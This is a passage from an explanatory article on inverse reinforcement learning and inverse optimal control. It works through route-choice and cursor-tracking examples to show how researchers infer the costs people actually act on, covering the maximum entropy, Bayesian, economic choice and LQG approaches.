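# Inverse reinforcement learning and the gap between the cost people are told to minimise and the cost they act on

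## The instructed cost and the cost a person acts on

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from the behaviour of a person, animal or machine which reward it is pursuing. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use the name for the methods that address the problem. Control engineers call the same inference inverse optimal control (IOC) and usually apply it to continuous movements such as reaching or steering. Researchers have used both in experiments where participants are told what to aim for but often seem to aim for something slightly different.

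Suppose an experimenter asks a person to keep a cursor on a target that wanders across a screen, and the cursor follows the target but always lags slightly behind. The person may be trying to eliminate the lag but lack the skill to do so. Or they may have a different goal, such as staying close to the target without working their hand too hard. In that case the lag is not a failure, and more practice might not remove it.

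### Three costs

A cost function assigns a number to situations and actions, and the person tries to keep that number low. A reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed. Engineers tend to use costs, and computer scientists tend to use rewards.

The *instructed cost* is the one the experimenter states, through words, points or payment. It is often less exact than it looks. In *Different Patterns of Neural Activity Characterize Motor Skill Performance* (2022), people moved a blue box on a screen by squeezing a pad between thumb and finger. The experimenters told them to keep it inside a moving white box for as long as possible, and after each 12-second trial showed them how long they had managed. Under that rule, a person can trail the target without penalty as long as the blue box stays inside the white one. The participants in *Delay adaptation does not transfer* (2025) had to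 follow a target as accurately as possible. Any lag counts against them, but the instruction doesn't specify whether one large miss is worse than several small ones. To calculate with such an instruction, a researcher has to decide how to penalise errors, and a common choice is the squared distance between cursor and target, added up over the trial.

The *implicit cost* is the one that the person's behaviour actually minimises, whether or not the person could state it. For the tracking task it might be

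cost = sum over all time steps of (distance² + *c* × movement²)

where distance is the gap that remains after each step, movement is how far the person moved the cursor in that step, and *c* is how much the person minds moving. The second term is an effort cost. The instruction sets *c* to zero. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, use a cost of this kind for people who track a target with a mouse, and they leave open whether the effort is bodily or mental.

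The *inferred cost* is the researcher's estimate of the implicit cost. It depends on which forms of cost the researcher allowed and what they assumed about the person's eyesight, hand movements and beliefs. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the error can appear in the estimate as a preference.

*On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) was an early attempt to infer costs from human tracking. Obermayer and Muckler took published equations describing how people steer and track, assumed that each person was optimising, and computed the cost weights that would make the behaviour optimal. Several weights came out negative, which, read literally, meant that those people regarded some kinds of error as desirable. Obermayer and Muckler looked for the fault in their own assumptions. They had allowed only squared costs, so a person who minimised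 the absolute size of the error might look irrational. The published equations might also have left out people's responses to finer features of the error, such as its acceleration. By adding one such missing response to one of the equations, they could make the negative weight disappear, even though the person's behaviour was the same.

### States, actions and later consequences

Tracking is a *sequential task*, meaning that each movement changes the situation in which the person chooses the next one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the Markov decision process, the standard description of such tasks in both economics and machine learning.

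- The *state* *s* is whatever about the present situation bears on what happens next. In the tracking task it includes the positions of target and cursor.
- The *action* *a* is what the person does in that state.
- The *transition rule* *p*(*s′*|*s*,*a*) gives the probability of each next state *s′*.
- The *reward* *r*(*s*,*a*) is the payoff for taking action *a* in state *s*, or minus the cost.
- The *discount factor* β, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A reward *t* steps ahead counts for β to the power *t* of its face value.

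A *policy* is a rule that says which action the person takes in each state, or how probably. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions. The value of a policy from a given state is the total discounted reward that a person can expect from following it:

*V*(*s*) = expected sum of *r*₀ + β*r*₁ + β²*r*₂ + …

The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, written *Q*(*s*,*a*), is the immediate reward plus β times the expected value of the next state, assuming the person chooses well from then on. All these expectations depend on the transition rule, and a person can only use the rule they believe in. That belief is the person's *internal model*, and it may be false.

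Discounting matters even in a task as small as this one. Suppose that the target moves by the same distance *v* at every step, and that the person knows this and sees and moves perfectly. The policy that minimises the discounted version of the cost above then settles into a constant lag:

lag = (1 − β) × *c* × *v*

Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the target moves 10 millimetres a step. A person who considers only the present step (β = 0) trails by 5 millimetres, while someone with the same dislike of movement and a β of 0.9 trails by half a millimetre. The hand has to move at the target's speed in either case, so catching up takes extra effort only once, while the smaller gap is a benefit at every later step. When the target moves erratically, even a patient person does well to hang back a little, because following every jump in full requires large movements, some of which the person must soon reverse.

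### Forward and inverse modelling

In *forward modelling* the researcher assumes a cost, computes the behaviour that would minimise it and compares the result with what people do. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, describe this as the common practice in research on human movement. With the lag equation, the researcher would pick values for *c* and β and predict the lag. In *inverse modelling* the researcher instead measures the lag and solves for the cost.

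The equation also helps explain why the inverse problem is harder. A lag of half a millimetre fits *c* = 0.5 with β = 0.9 and *c* = 0.05 with β = 0 equally well. A person with the first pair of values dislikes movement ten times as much as a person with the second, but we can't distinguish them from the lag alone.

Two studies that Obermayer and Muckler recount show that forward modelling has its own weakness. In 1962 R. W. Roig compared a human operator with automatic controllers built to minimise the root-mean-square tracking error. The person scored about as well as a controller with tight limits on its output, but their moment-by-moment records differed. Agreement in the final score is therefore weak evidence that a person shares the assumed cost. In 1960 T. Leonard took equations fitted to human trackers and varied their parameters to see whether other settings would score better. He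 concluded that trained people often come close to the smallest squared error their limitations allow. The exception was in a simulated F-80 jet, where the subject had controlled the ailerons (the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft) only loosely and concentrated on pitch. A poor score on one part of a task may therefore only mean that the person cared more about another part.

Researchers can also infer a cost from behaviour and then use it to predict new behaviour. In *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* (2013), eight people guided a cursor to a target. The researchers inferred how each person traded effort against reward from their movements in a simple linear setting. They then used these inferred trade-offs to predict the same person's movements in two harder settings, one nonlinear and the other both nonlinear and noisy. This is a stricter test than checking how well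 the model fits the original movements, since a wrong cost can easily reproduce the behaviour it was inferred from.

### Where the question came from

The inverse problem is older than the name "inverse reinforcement learning". In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Kalaba and Bellman (1963) asked which criterion or criteria lead to a given optimal policy under the constraints of the problem. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave a complete analysis for a restricted class of linear systems with squared costs and a single control variable. He looked for *all* the costs under which a given control rule is optimal, which allowed for more than one answer. Obermayer and Muckler applied his results to human operators. In 2010 and 2011, Mombaur and colleagues and Berret and colleagues adapted the approach to more complex biological movement.

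Economists developed a similar method separately. Daniel McFadden modelled single choices among a few options in the 1970s, and John Rust extended the method to sequences of choices in 1987. Economists estimate preferences so that they can predict what people will do under untried conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, so past data hold little information about what a lower tax would do. Researchers estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how owners with the same preferences would behave under other taxes. They could not have done this from a record of past behaviour without modelling the preferences behind it. Cognitive scientists use a related method, inverse planning, to model how an onlooker guesses another person's goals and beliefs from that person's actions.

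In machine learning, Stuart Russell raised the problem in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for it and two reasons to study it. The first reason was scientific. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, looked promising as a model of how animals and people learn, but a scientist cannot apply it without knowing the reward. Lecture notes from McGill University (2024) give the examples of foraging bees and singing birds, which cannot report their rewards.

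The second motive was to build capable agents. The reward in chess is obvious, but a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is hard to write down, and it is easier to let the machine watch someone who can do the task. Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward rather than copying the policy, because the reward is often a much more compact description of the behaviour. A machine that has the reward can also work out what to do in states that the demonstrator never visited. Anyone who wants machines to learn what people value in this way faces the problem of the lagging cursor, because a machine may mistake a person's tiredness, haste or false beliefs for something the person wants, and then pursue it in situations where the person would have acted quite differently.

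### Other explanations of a departure from instructions

A cost that the experimenter did not mention is one of several possible explanations for the gap. That cost is usually taken to be effort, but it could also be time, risk or habit. In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* (2017), people corrected their errors only partly. A model with an added penalty for making the correction fitted the data well, while several common models without the penalty did not. The data did not show whether the penalty stood for energy, time or computation. Risk aversion would also have fitted the data, and in principle so would a mistake in how people updated their beliefs about the target's position. The researchers thought such a mistake unlikely, because the stimulus stayed on the screen and people had plenty of time to adjust.

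False beliefs are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a person who minimises exactly the instructed cost will still behave suboptimally if their internal model is wrong. Straub and Rothkopf describe a person who follows a randomly jumping target but believes it has a velocity. The person continues in the direction of the last few jumps, overshoots and has to come back. Researchers can sometimes settle the matter by treating the reward as known. In a study of professional tennis cited by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues reasoned that a server presumably wants to win the game, so they attributed poor choices of where to serve to distorted beliefs about what works. But in a laboratory task where effort may also matter, the researcher knows neither the cost nor the beliefs in advance.

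Muscle noise scatters the cursor roughly evenly around the target, but noise in the senses can make the cursor lag. A person who sees a moving target poorly does best to average several recent glimpses, and that average trails behind the target's current position. Poor eyesight and reaction time can therefore each produce a lag without any dislike of movement. Obermayer and Muckler removed the reaction delay from their equations before inferring any cost, because they assumed it was inadvertent and no part of the person's attempt to track well. That assumption is reasonable, but it is the researchers' own, and the inferred cost depends on it.

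People may also not plan as far ahead as would be best for the task, or may be unable to find the best policy. In the lag equation, a short planning horizon has the same effect as a strong dislike of effort. Rawat and Rust note that there is still relatively little work on inferring rewards from people with a limited ability to optimise, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from mistaken beliefs.

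Finally, the person may have understood the instructions differently from the experimenter, or the instructions may have been ambiguous. A participant who hears "keep the cursor on the target" as "keep them touching" will tolerate a lag that the experimenter, who measures squared distance, counts as error. Obermayer and Muckler thought this was a general fault of tracking experiments. They wrote that instructions usually implied some loose reduction of error, whereas a full statement of the goal would have to say how much each kind of error matters and how much the use of the controls matters relative to error. They admitted that they did not know how best to convey such a goal to a participant, and until someone did, they expected to go on collecting data from "various different subjects doing various different tasks at their own whimsy".

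## How inverse reinforcement learning gets a cost from choices

Suppose experimenters tell people to cross a town as quickly as possible and offer them two routes at a time. When both routes are flat and take 10 and 12 minutes, people choose the faster one 73% of the time. When the 10-minute route goes over a hill and the 12-minute route is flat, they choose the flat one 73% of the time. The instructions didn't mention hills, but these people seem to mind them, and inverse reinforcement learning is a way to work out how much.

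The researcher lists what people might care about and assumes a rule that turns costs into choices. The researcher then computes how probable the observed choices would be under a given set of costs, and adjusts the costs to make that probability as high as possible. Methods differ mostly in the rule they assume and in what they return, which may be a policy, a single estimate of the cost, or a probability for every cost considered.

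### Features

Researchers call the measurable properties that people might care about *features*. In the route experiment these are minutes and hills. Most of the older methods assume that the cost is a weighted sum of features:

cost of a route = *w*₁ × minutes + *w*₂ × hills

The instructed cost sets *w*₂ to zero, and the researcher wants to know which weights people actually use.

The researcher can only find weights for the features on the list, and leaving one out can distort the weights of the others. Suppose the list leaves out hills and people faced each pair of routes equally often. They took the shorter route 73% of the time in one comparison and 27% in the other, so the two cancel out, and the best estimate is that people do not care about time at all.

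A long list of features is less of a problem than it may seem. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for their method, the bound on the error in the measured feature averages grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early method that does not need the true weights. Their example was driving, where people trade off following distance, speed, lane changes and much else. Both could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the weights for driving well. So they looked for a policy that would score as well as the demonstrator whatever the weights were.

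For any policy π, let *f*(*s*) be the list of feature values in state *s*. The policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals it accumulates on average:

μ(π) = expected sum of *f*(*s*₀) + β*f*(*s*₁) + β²*f*(*s*₂) + …

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, *w*·μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same value under every *w*. If their feature expectations are within distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε, provided *w* has length at most 1.

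The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the set. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below ε. A designer can then pick a policy from the set by hand, or the machine can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that its average feature values match the demonstrator's. If the true reward also depends on something outside the feature list, the machine may do worse than the demonstrator, by an amount at most proportional to the size of the omission.

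Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. This matters little if the aim is a machine that drives well. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning how an expert solves a task from learning why the expert behaves that way. Feature matching mostly learns how. In the second route comparison, people average 11.46 minutes and 0.27 hills per trip. A machine that takes the flat route on a random 73% of trips matches both averages exactly, but its designer still does not know how much cost people assign to a hill.

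Looking for weights that make all of a person's choices optimal doesn't work, because it leaves no room for choices that are slightly worse than the best. If someone takes a flat 12-minute route over a flat 10-minute one, that choice is optimal only if minutes have zero weight. If the same person sometimes climbs the hill and sometimes avoids it, hills must have zero weight too. The only weights that fit are then all zero, and these tell us nothing because they make any behaviour optimal.

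### A rule for imperfect choices

The usual remedy is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that better options are exponentially more likely:

probability of an option = exp(−α × its cost) / sum of exp(−α × cost) over all options

Here α measures how consistently the person picks the cheaper option. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the best. With two options, the formula reduces to

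log(odds of choosing the cheaper option) = α × (difference in cost)

where the odds are the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not doing so.

Odds of 73 to 27 have a natural logarithm of almost exactly 1, so if we set α to 1 for now, the less popular route in each comparison costs 1 unit more than the other. In the flat comparison, the less popular route takes 2 extra minutes, so each minute costs 0.5 units. In the hilly comparison, the flat 12-minute route costs 6 units, so the hilly 10-minute route costs 7. Its 10 minutes account for 5 of those units and the hill for the other 2, which is as much as 4 extra minutes on a flat route.

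Two percentages are just enough to fix two weights, so testing the rule itself requires a third comparison. If the rule and the weights are right, people should split evenly between the hilly 10-minute route and a flat 14-minute one, and should choose a flat 10-minute route over a flat 14-minute one about 88% of the time.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, trace the rule's wide use in psychology, economics and AI, and offer a justification for it. Suppose we know only that a person settles for options whose reward is, on average, within some amount of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the highest *entropy*, meaning that it is the most spread out and assumes the least beyond what we know. A person who settles for less has a lower α. This argument is a reason to use the rule when we lack better information,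 but it is not evidence that people follow it.

Jeon and colleagues also point to an assumption about which options the person chose between. The formula sums over all of them. In the route experiment, the researcher knows the options because the experimenters presented them. When someone freely demonstrates a task, the researcher usually assumes that they chose among every path they could have taken. If a walker goes over the hill because they don't know about the flat road, a researcher who counts the flat road as an option will underestimate how much the walker dislikes hills.

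### From one choice to a sequence

In a sequential task, the cost of a choice includes the costs that come after it. Suppose the person now starts at a fork. The east road is flat and reaches the destination in 12 minutes. The west road is flat and reaches a junction in 4 minutes. From there, a flat road to the destination takes 8 more minutes and a hilly one takes 6.

Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential rule to whole paths:

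probability of a path = exp(−cost of the path) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. They set α to 1, which lets the weights absorb it. With the weights from before, the flat paths cost 6 units each and the hilly one costs 7. The rule gives each flat path a probability of 42% and the hilly path 16%.

Ziebart and colleagues derived this rule from feature matching. Many patterns of behaviour can produce the same average minutes and hills, and Abbeel and Ng had no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the pattern with the highest entropy, which reflects no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. Maximising entropy while matching the averages gives the exponential formula, with one weight for each average. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement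 Learning* that these weights start out as penalties for failing to match the averages, and can be interpreted as the weights of a reward function.

Adding up every path is easy with three of them and impossible in a city, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The solution is to work backwards from the destination, with a modified version of the values *Q* and *V*. In terms of rewards:

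*Q*(*s*,*a*) = *r*(*s*,*a*) + β × expected *V*(next state)

*V*(*s*) = (1/α) × log of the sum of exp(α*Q*(*s*,*a*)) over all actions *a*

probability of *a* in *s* = exp(α*Q*(*s*,*a*)) / sum of exp(α*Q*) over all actions

The ordinary value of a state assumes that the person takes the best action from then on. The *soft value* replaces the maximum with a logarithm of a sum, which is always somewhat higher than the maximum and approaches it as α grows.

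We can apply this to the west road, using costs instead of rewards and no discounting. From the junction, the flat road costs 4 units and the hilly one costs 5, so the soft cost of being at the junction is −log(exp(−4) + exp(−5)), or 3.69. The 4 minutes before the junction add 2, so the west road costs 5.69 and the east road costs 6. People should therefore take the west road 58% of the time, and 73% of those who do should then take the flat road. Multiplying these gives 42% for the west road followed by the flat one, the same as before.

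So a fork with two routes onward is worth slightly more than the better route alone. Whether that makes sense depends on why people's choices vary.

### Adjusting the weights

Working backwards gives the probability of every choice under one set of weights. To improve the weights, the algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues then works forwards from the start, computing how often the model would visit each state and so how many minutes and hills it would accumulate on average. Each weight then changes in proportion to the mismatch:

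new weight = old weight + step size × (predicted average − observed average)

Inverse reinforcement learning can start from the instructed cost of 0.5 units for a minute and nothing for a hill. In the hilly comparison, the model then predicts that people will climb the hill on 73% of trips, but they climb it on 27%, so the method raises the cost of a hill. The model also predicts an average trip of 10.54 minutes, but people average 11.46, so the method lowers the cost of a minute. The flat comparison corrects this second change, which is a mistake. Once a minute costs less than 0.5, the model predicts that people will take the longer flat route more often than they do. The adjustments stop at 0.5 units for a minute and 2 for a hill, where the predicted averages for minutes and hills match people's in both comparisons.

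These are also the weights that make the observed choices most probable. When the outcome of each action is certain, this probability has no local maximum below the global one, so the search can start from any weights. The method returns a single estimate of the weights and the corresponding policy.

Ziebart and colleagues tried it on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips. They then predicted the drivers' paths on the other 7,403, given the start and the destination. On average, the predicted path shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route based on the speed of each road. At least nine tenths of the path matched on 53% of trips,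 compared with 43% for the fastest route.

The inferred costs are in seconds, so they show how much extra driving time a driver would apparently accept to avoid a turn or a mile of local road. Part of the difference between the two models may still be about time, because the fastest-route model accounted only for distance and speed. A turn across traffic also takes time, so some of the inferred dislike of turning may just reflect the wait.

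The path formula also gives too much weight to gambles when outcomes are random, because it multiplies exp(−cost) by the probability of the outcomes along the path. Suppose a road with a level crossing takes 6 minutes if the gate is open and 18 if it is closed, with equal chances. It averages 12 minutes, the same as the flat road next to it. At 0.5 units a minute, the 2008 formula predicts that people will choose the crossing 91% of the time. If they actually split evenly, fitting the formula requires adding a penalty of 2.3 units, or more than four and a half minutes, to the road with the crossing. A researcher might then wrongly report that risk-neutral people are strongly averse to risk.

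Ziebart and colleagues knew that their formula was an approximation, and assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. In 2010, Ziebart's group removed the problem by maximising *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's own actions, given what they know at the time, and not in the outcomes of those actions. The soft value formulas above are this corrected version, since they average over next states before taking any exponential. They predict an even split at the crossing. Gleave and Toyer advise using causal entropy whenever outcomes are random, and call it the most popular formulation of IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games with very large populations of players.

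### A distribution over costs

A single estimate hides how much the data leave open. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead start from a *prior*, a probability for each possible reward function before seeing any behaviour. They update it with Bayes' theorem:

probability of *R* given the choices ∝ prior probability of *R* × probability of the choices given *R*

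The result is the *posterior*, a distribution over reward functions. Suppose the percentages in the route experiment come from 100 choices of each kind and the prior favours no particular weights. The most probable estimate is still that people dislike a hill as much as 4 extra minutes of travel, but anything from about 3 to 6 minutes is plausible. With ten choices of each kind, we could not even be sure that people mind a longer journey.

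The prior lets researchers include what they already know about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that keeps most rewards near zero if researchers expect few states to matter, and one with peaks at high and low rewards if the task has a goal. With little data, the inferred reward depends heavily on the choice of prior.

The posterior can rarely be computed exactly, so they draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, steps from one candidate reward function to a neighbouring one, and accepts or rejects each step so that it visits candidates in proportion to their probability. It recomputes the optimal policy only when a step has changed it, which saves much of the computation. To get a single answer, they recommend averaging the samples. The most probable reward function can be unrepresentative, because the posterior typically has several peaks. However, Choi and Kim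 (2011) showed in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier IRL algorithms amount to finding the most probable reward function under some choice of prior and likelihood.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on simulated agents in random tasks of 10 to 1,000 states. Some agents had not quite finished learning, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's original algorithm, which assumes an optimal demonstrator. But it needs a lot of computation, and as of 2022, according to Gleave and Toyer, researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a newer sampler, ValueWalk, and compares it with PolicyWalk and other methods on several control tasks.

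Ramachandran and Amir's method also assumes a different rule of choice, the exponential formula with the ordinary *Q*, which is calculated as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step on. Under this rule, the west road at the first fork costs 2 + 4 = 6 units, the same as the east road.

| Path | Cost | Probability with soft values | Probability with ordinary values |
|---|---|---|---|
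| West, then flat | 6 | 42% | 37% |
| West, then hilly | 7 | 16% | 13% |
| East | 6 | 42% | 50% |

Under ordinary values, two flat paths of the same length get different probabilities because one passes through a junction. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect. In their example, three equally good paths get probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% because two share their first road. They also found that a model of this kind predicted the taxi drivers' paths slightly less well, matching 77.3% of the distance.

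People may not behave like the soft version, though. Someone who forgets about the junction until they reach it, or who expects to choose well there, would take each road equally often at the first fork. If people split evenly and the researcher assumes soft values, the west road will seem to have an extra cost of 0.31 units, and the researcher may conclude that people would walk an extra 38 seconds to avoid it. An experimenter would need about 300 choices at that fork to reliably tell a 58% preference from an even split.

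### Consistency and the scale of the costs

We set α to 1 without any evidence. The choice probabilities depend only on α multiplied by the cost, so doubling α and halving every weight changes nothing a researcher could observe. For example, the route data fit α = 1 with weights of 0.5 per minute and 2 per hill just as well as α = 2 with weights of 0.25 and 1.

Under one description, the person cares a good deal about their time but chooses carelessly, while under the other they care half as much but choose more carefully. The same ambiguity arises when comparing people. If a second person takes the shorter flat route 88% of the time, the difference between the routes is 2 units for them instead of 1. They may be keener to save time, or they may choose more carefully.

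A hill counts as much as 4 minutes in every case, because α cancels out of the ratio. Researchers can therefore compare people's trade-offs, as long as α is the same across each person's choices.

It may not be. Suppose that people choose between flat routes with α = 1 but find hilly ones harder to compare, so that α drops to 0.5. Log odds of 1 then require a cost difference of 2 units, which makes the hill worth 3 units, or 6 minutes. If the hill instead makes people pay more attention, and α rises to 2, it is worth only 3 minutes. The percentages are the same throughout. (People may also misjudge how long a route will take, which is an error of perception and needs a model of its own.)

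Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, allows α to vary from state to state. Data from only one person can't separate a state's cost from its α, because the two appear only as a product. Lerner proposes to separate them by observing several people who share the same cost but are inconsistent in different states. The method would attribute what they have in common to the cost and their differences to inconsistency. It recovered the correct parameters in a small simulated grid world, but Lerner did not carry out the planned tests on human data.

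The assumption that everyone shares the same cost is doubtful in research on implicit costs, although Lerner considers it fair when everyone has received the same clear instructions. If some participants mind effort more than others, the method will attribute the difference to carelessness. If everyone finds the same hill confusing, the method will count their confusion as a cost.

### The same model in economics

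Economists had reached the soft value formulas in the 1980s from a different starting point. Their *dynamic discrete choice* models assume that people always pick the best option. Rawat and Rust describe a person whose reward for action *a* is *r*(*s*,*a*) + *e*(*a*), where *e*(*a*) is a temporary influence that the person knows about and the researcher does not, so the choices look random to the researcher. For example, a walker may take the longer flat route today because it goes past the bakery.

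Suppose these influences follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, and are independent across options and occasions. The Boltzmann formula then gives the exact probability of each action, and the expected value of the best option is exactly the soft value, with α equal to 1 divided by the scale of the influences. Rawat and Rust show that the same formulas follow if a person receives a bonus for the entropy of their own policy, which is how the IRL literature usually presents them. For this reason, Rawat and Rust call causal-entropy IRL "nearly isomorphic" to the economic model.

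Economists also estimate the weights much as Ziebart's algorithm does, searching over weights in an outer loop and solving for the soft values in an inner one. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced a shortcut that avoids solving the whole task again for every new set of weights. The log odds of two actions give the difference in their values, so a researcher can estimate that difference directly from how often people choose each action. The calculation for the two pairs of routes used the same idea.

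The models differ in how they explain the 27% of walkers who take a flat 12-minute route when a flat 10-minute one is available. Ramachandran and Amir treat the choice as an error. In the economic model, these walkers have a reason that the researcher can't see, so their implicit cost on that day favours the longer route. In the entropy account, they like to vary their choices, but Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their policy. Rawat and Rust mention a more plausible explanation from 2015 work by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay. If it takes effort to find out which option is better, a person who economises on that effort will choose according to a formula of the same form. That result covers only single choices.

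How far people depart from their instructions depends on which reading is right. If the 27% chose in error, the walkers were trying to save time, and their cost differs from the instructed one only in counting the hill. If they had their reasons, their cost also differs in a way that the weights for minutes and hills do not show. Under the economic reading, a junction should be worth more than its best exit because a walker who arrives there will know which road suits them that day. Having a choice of roads would add no such value if the variation were only error.

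### Costs from neural networks

A weighted sum can't represent a dislike of hills that people have only when they are late, unless the researcher adds that combination as a feature. A neural network can learn such combinations by itself. Training can follow the same principle as before, except that the mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour is now used to adjust the network's many parameters instead of one weight per feature. Rawat and Rust describe how Guided Cost Learning, a 2016 method by Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, made this practical for continuous movement. It estimates the mismatch from sampled behaviour and runs only a few steps of policy learning after each change to the cost.

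A team working on Google Maps fitted a cost with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of. The cost reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and using it improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

A cost of this kind doesn't assign a single number to a hill. A researcher can add a hill to a route and see how much the network's cost changes, but the change may be different for every route. Liang and colleagues (2025), whose work Rawat and Rust cite, tried to recover readable preferences by training a simple choice model with ordinary weights to imitate the policy of a neural-network IRL model. The weights describe the simple model, so they describe the network only as accurately as the simple model imitates it. Where the two disagree, the researcher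 still doesn't know which feature was responsible.

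## Inferring costs from people who see and move imperfectly

In the route experiment, a single number, α, represented all the variation in people's choices. Researchers who study movement usually know more about where the variation comes from. People misjudge the position of a target, and their hand ends up slightly away from where they aimed. Researchers can measure these errors separately and include them in the model. They can then work out how much lag and wobble a person would show if they didn't mind effort, and treat only the remaining lag and wobble as evidence about the person's cost.

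### Closing part of the gap

The standard tool is linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action (linear), the costs are squares (quadratic), and the noise follows a bell curve (Gaussian). We can start without the noise. Let *x* be the gap between cursor and target, and *u* the movement that the person makes in one step:

*x′* = *x* + *u*

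cost = sum over all time steps of (*x*² + *cu*²)

This is the tracking cost from before, with a task term and an effort term. The best rule is *u* = −*Lx*, which means closing the same fraction *L* of the gap at every step, however large the gap is. Each step then leaves a fraction 1 − *L*, so from a starting gap *x* the costs add up to

*x*² × (1 + *cL*²) / (1 − (1 − *L*)²)

This total is smallest when

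*c* = (1 − *L*) / *L*²

A researcher who measures *L* can therefore calculate *c*. Someone who cares only about closing the gap has *c* = 0 and should close all of it at once, so *L* = 1. Someone who closes half of the gap at each step acts as if *c* = 2, and someone who closes a third of it acts as if *c* = 6. For a person with *c* = 2 who starts 10 millimetres away, the total cost is 300 units if they close the gap in one movement and 200 if they halve it at each step.

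When *L* is low, a small error in *L* causes a large error in *c*. A person who closes 10% of the gap at each step has a *c* of 90, and one who closes 11% has a *c* of about 74. When a computer records the cursor 60 times a second, people close only a small part of the gap in each frame, so *L* is usually low.

### Acting on a belief

A real person doesn't know *x* exactly and has to act on an estimate. The full LQG model has five parts:

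- The next state follows from the current state and the action, plus some noise.
- The person's observation is the true state plus some noise.
- The person's new belief is what they expected, plus *K* × (what they saw − what they expected).
- The action is −*L* × the belief.
- The cost is a task term plus an effort term.

The *Kalman gain K* is the weight the person gives to a new glimpse relative to their expectation. It is close to 1 for someone with sharp eyesight, and falls as their sight gets worse or the target's jumps get smaller. In practice the state includes several quantities, such as the positions of the target and cursor, so *K* and *L* are matrices, but the steps are the same. In the standard model *K* depends only on the noise and *L* only on the costs, so a researcher can calculate each without the other.

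Suppose the target's jumps have a standard deviation of 10 millimetres per step, and a person sees its position with an error of 14 millimetres. The best *K* is then one half. If this person's effort cost is zero, they put the cursor exactly where they believe the target to be, and on average the cursor closes half of the true gap at each step. A researcher who assumed perfect eyesight would calculate an effort cost of 2 instead of zero.

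This person's cursor also wobbles, because half of every error in seeing goes into the movement, adding about 7 millimetres of scatter per step. In this simple case, the wobble isn't enough to identify poor eyesight. A sharp-eyed person with an effort cost of 2 and a hand that scatters by 7 millimetres would produce movements with exactly the same statistics, so no amount of recording would distinguish the two. The experimenter could distinguish them by making the target easier to see, because only the person with poor eyesight would then close more of the gap at each step.

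### What the person knows and what the researcher knows

The person and the researcher each have an inference problem. The person infers the target's position from noisy glimpses. The researcher knows where the target and the cursor were, because the computer recorded both, but doesn't know what the person saw, what they believed or what commands they sent to their muscles. Many methods of inverse optimal control assume that the researcher knows these commands, which is reasonable for a robot but not for a person.

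The methods for route choice could treat each choice separately because its probability depended only on where the person was. This doesn't work when people act on beliefs, which carry over from one step to the next. If the cursor drifts to the left of a stationary target, the person probably thinks the target is further left than it is, and their next movement is likely to reflect the same mistake. So the researcher has to keep a running estimate of the person's belief.

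Schultheis and colleagues worked out how to do this in 2021. For any candidate cost, their algorithm goes through the recording as follows:

1. Calculate the *K* and *L* that would be best for a person with this cost.
2. Start with a probability distribution over what the person believes at the beginning.
3. Predict the next state and the person's next belief together.
4. Look up where the hand actually went, and note how probable the prediction made it.
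5. Use the hand's actual position to revise the distribution over the person's belief.
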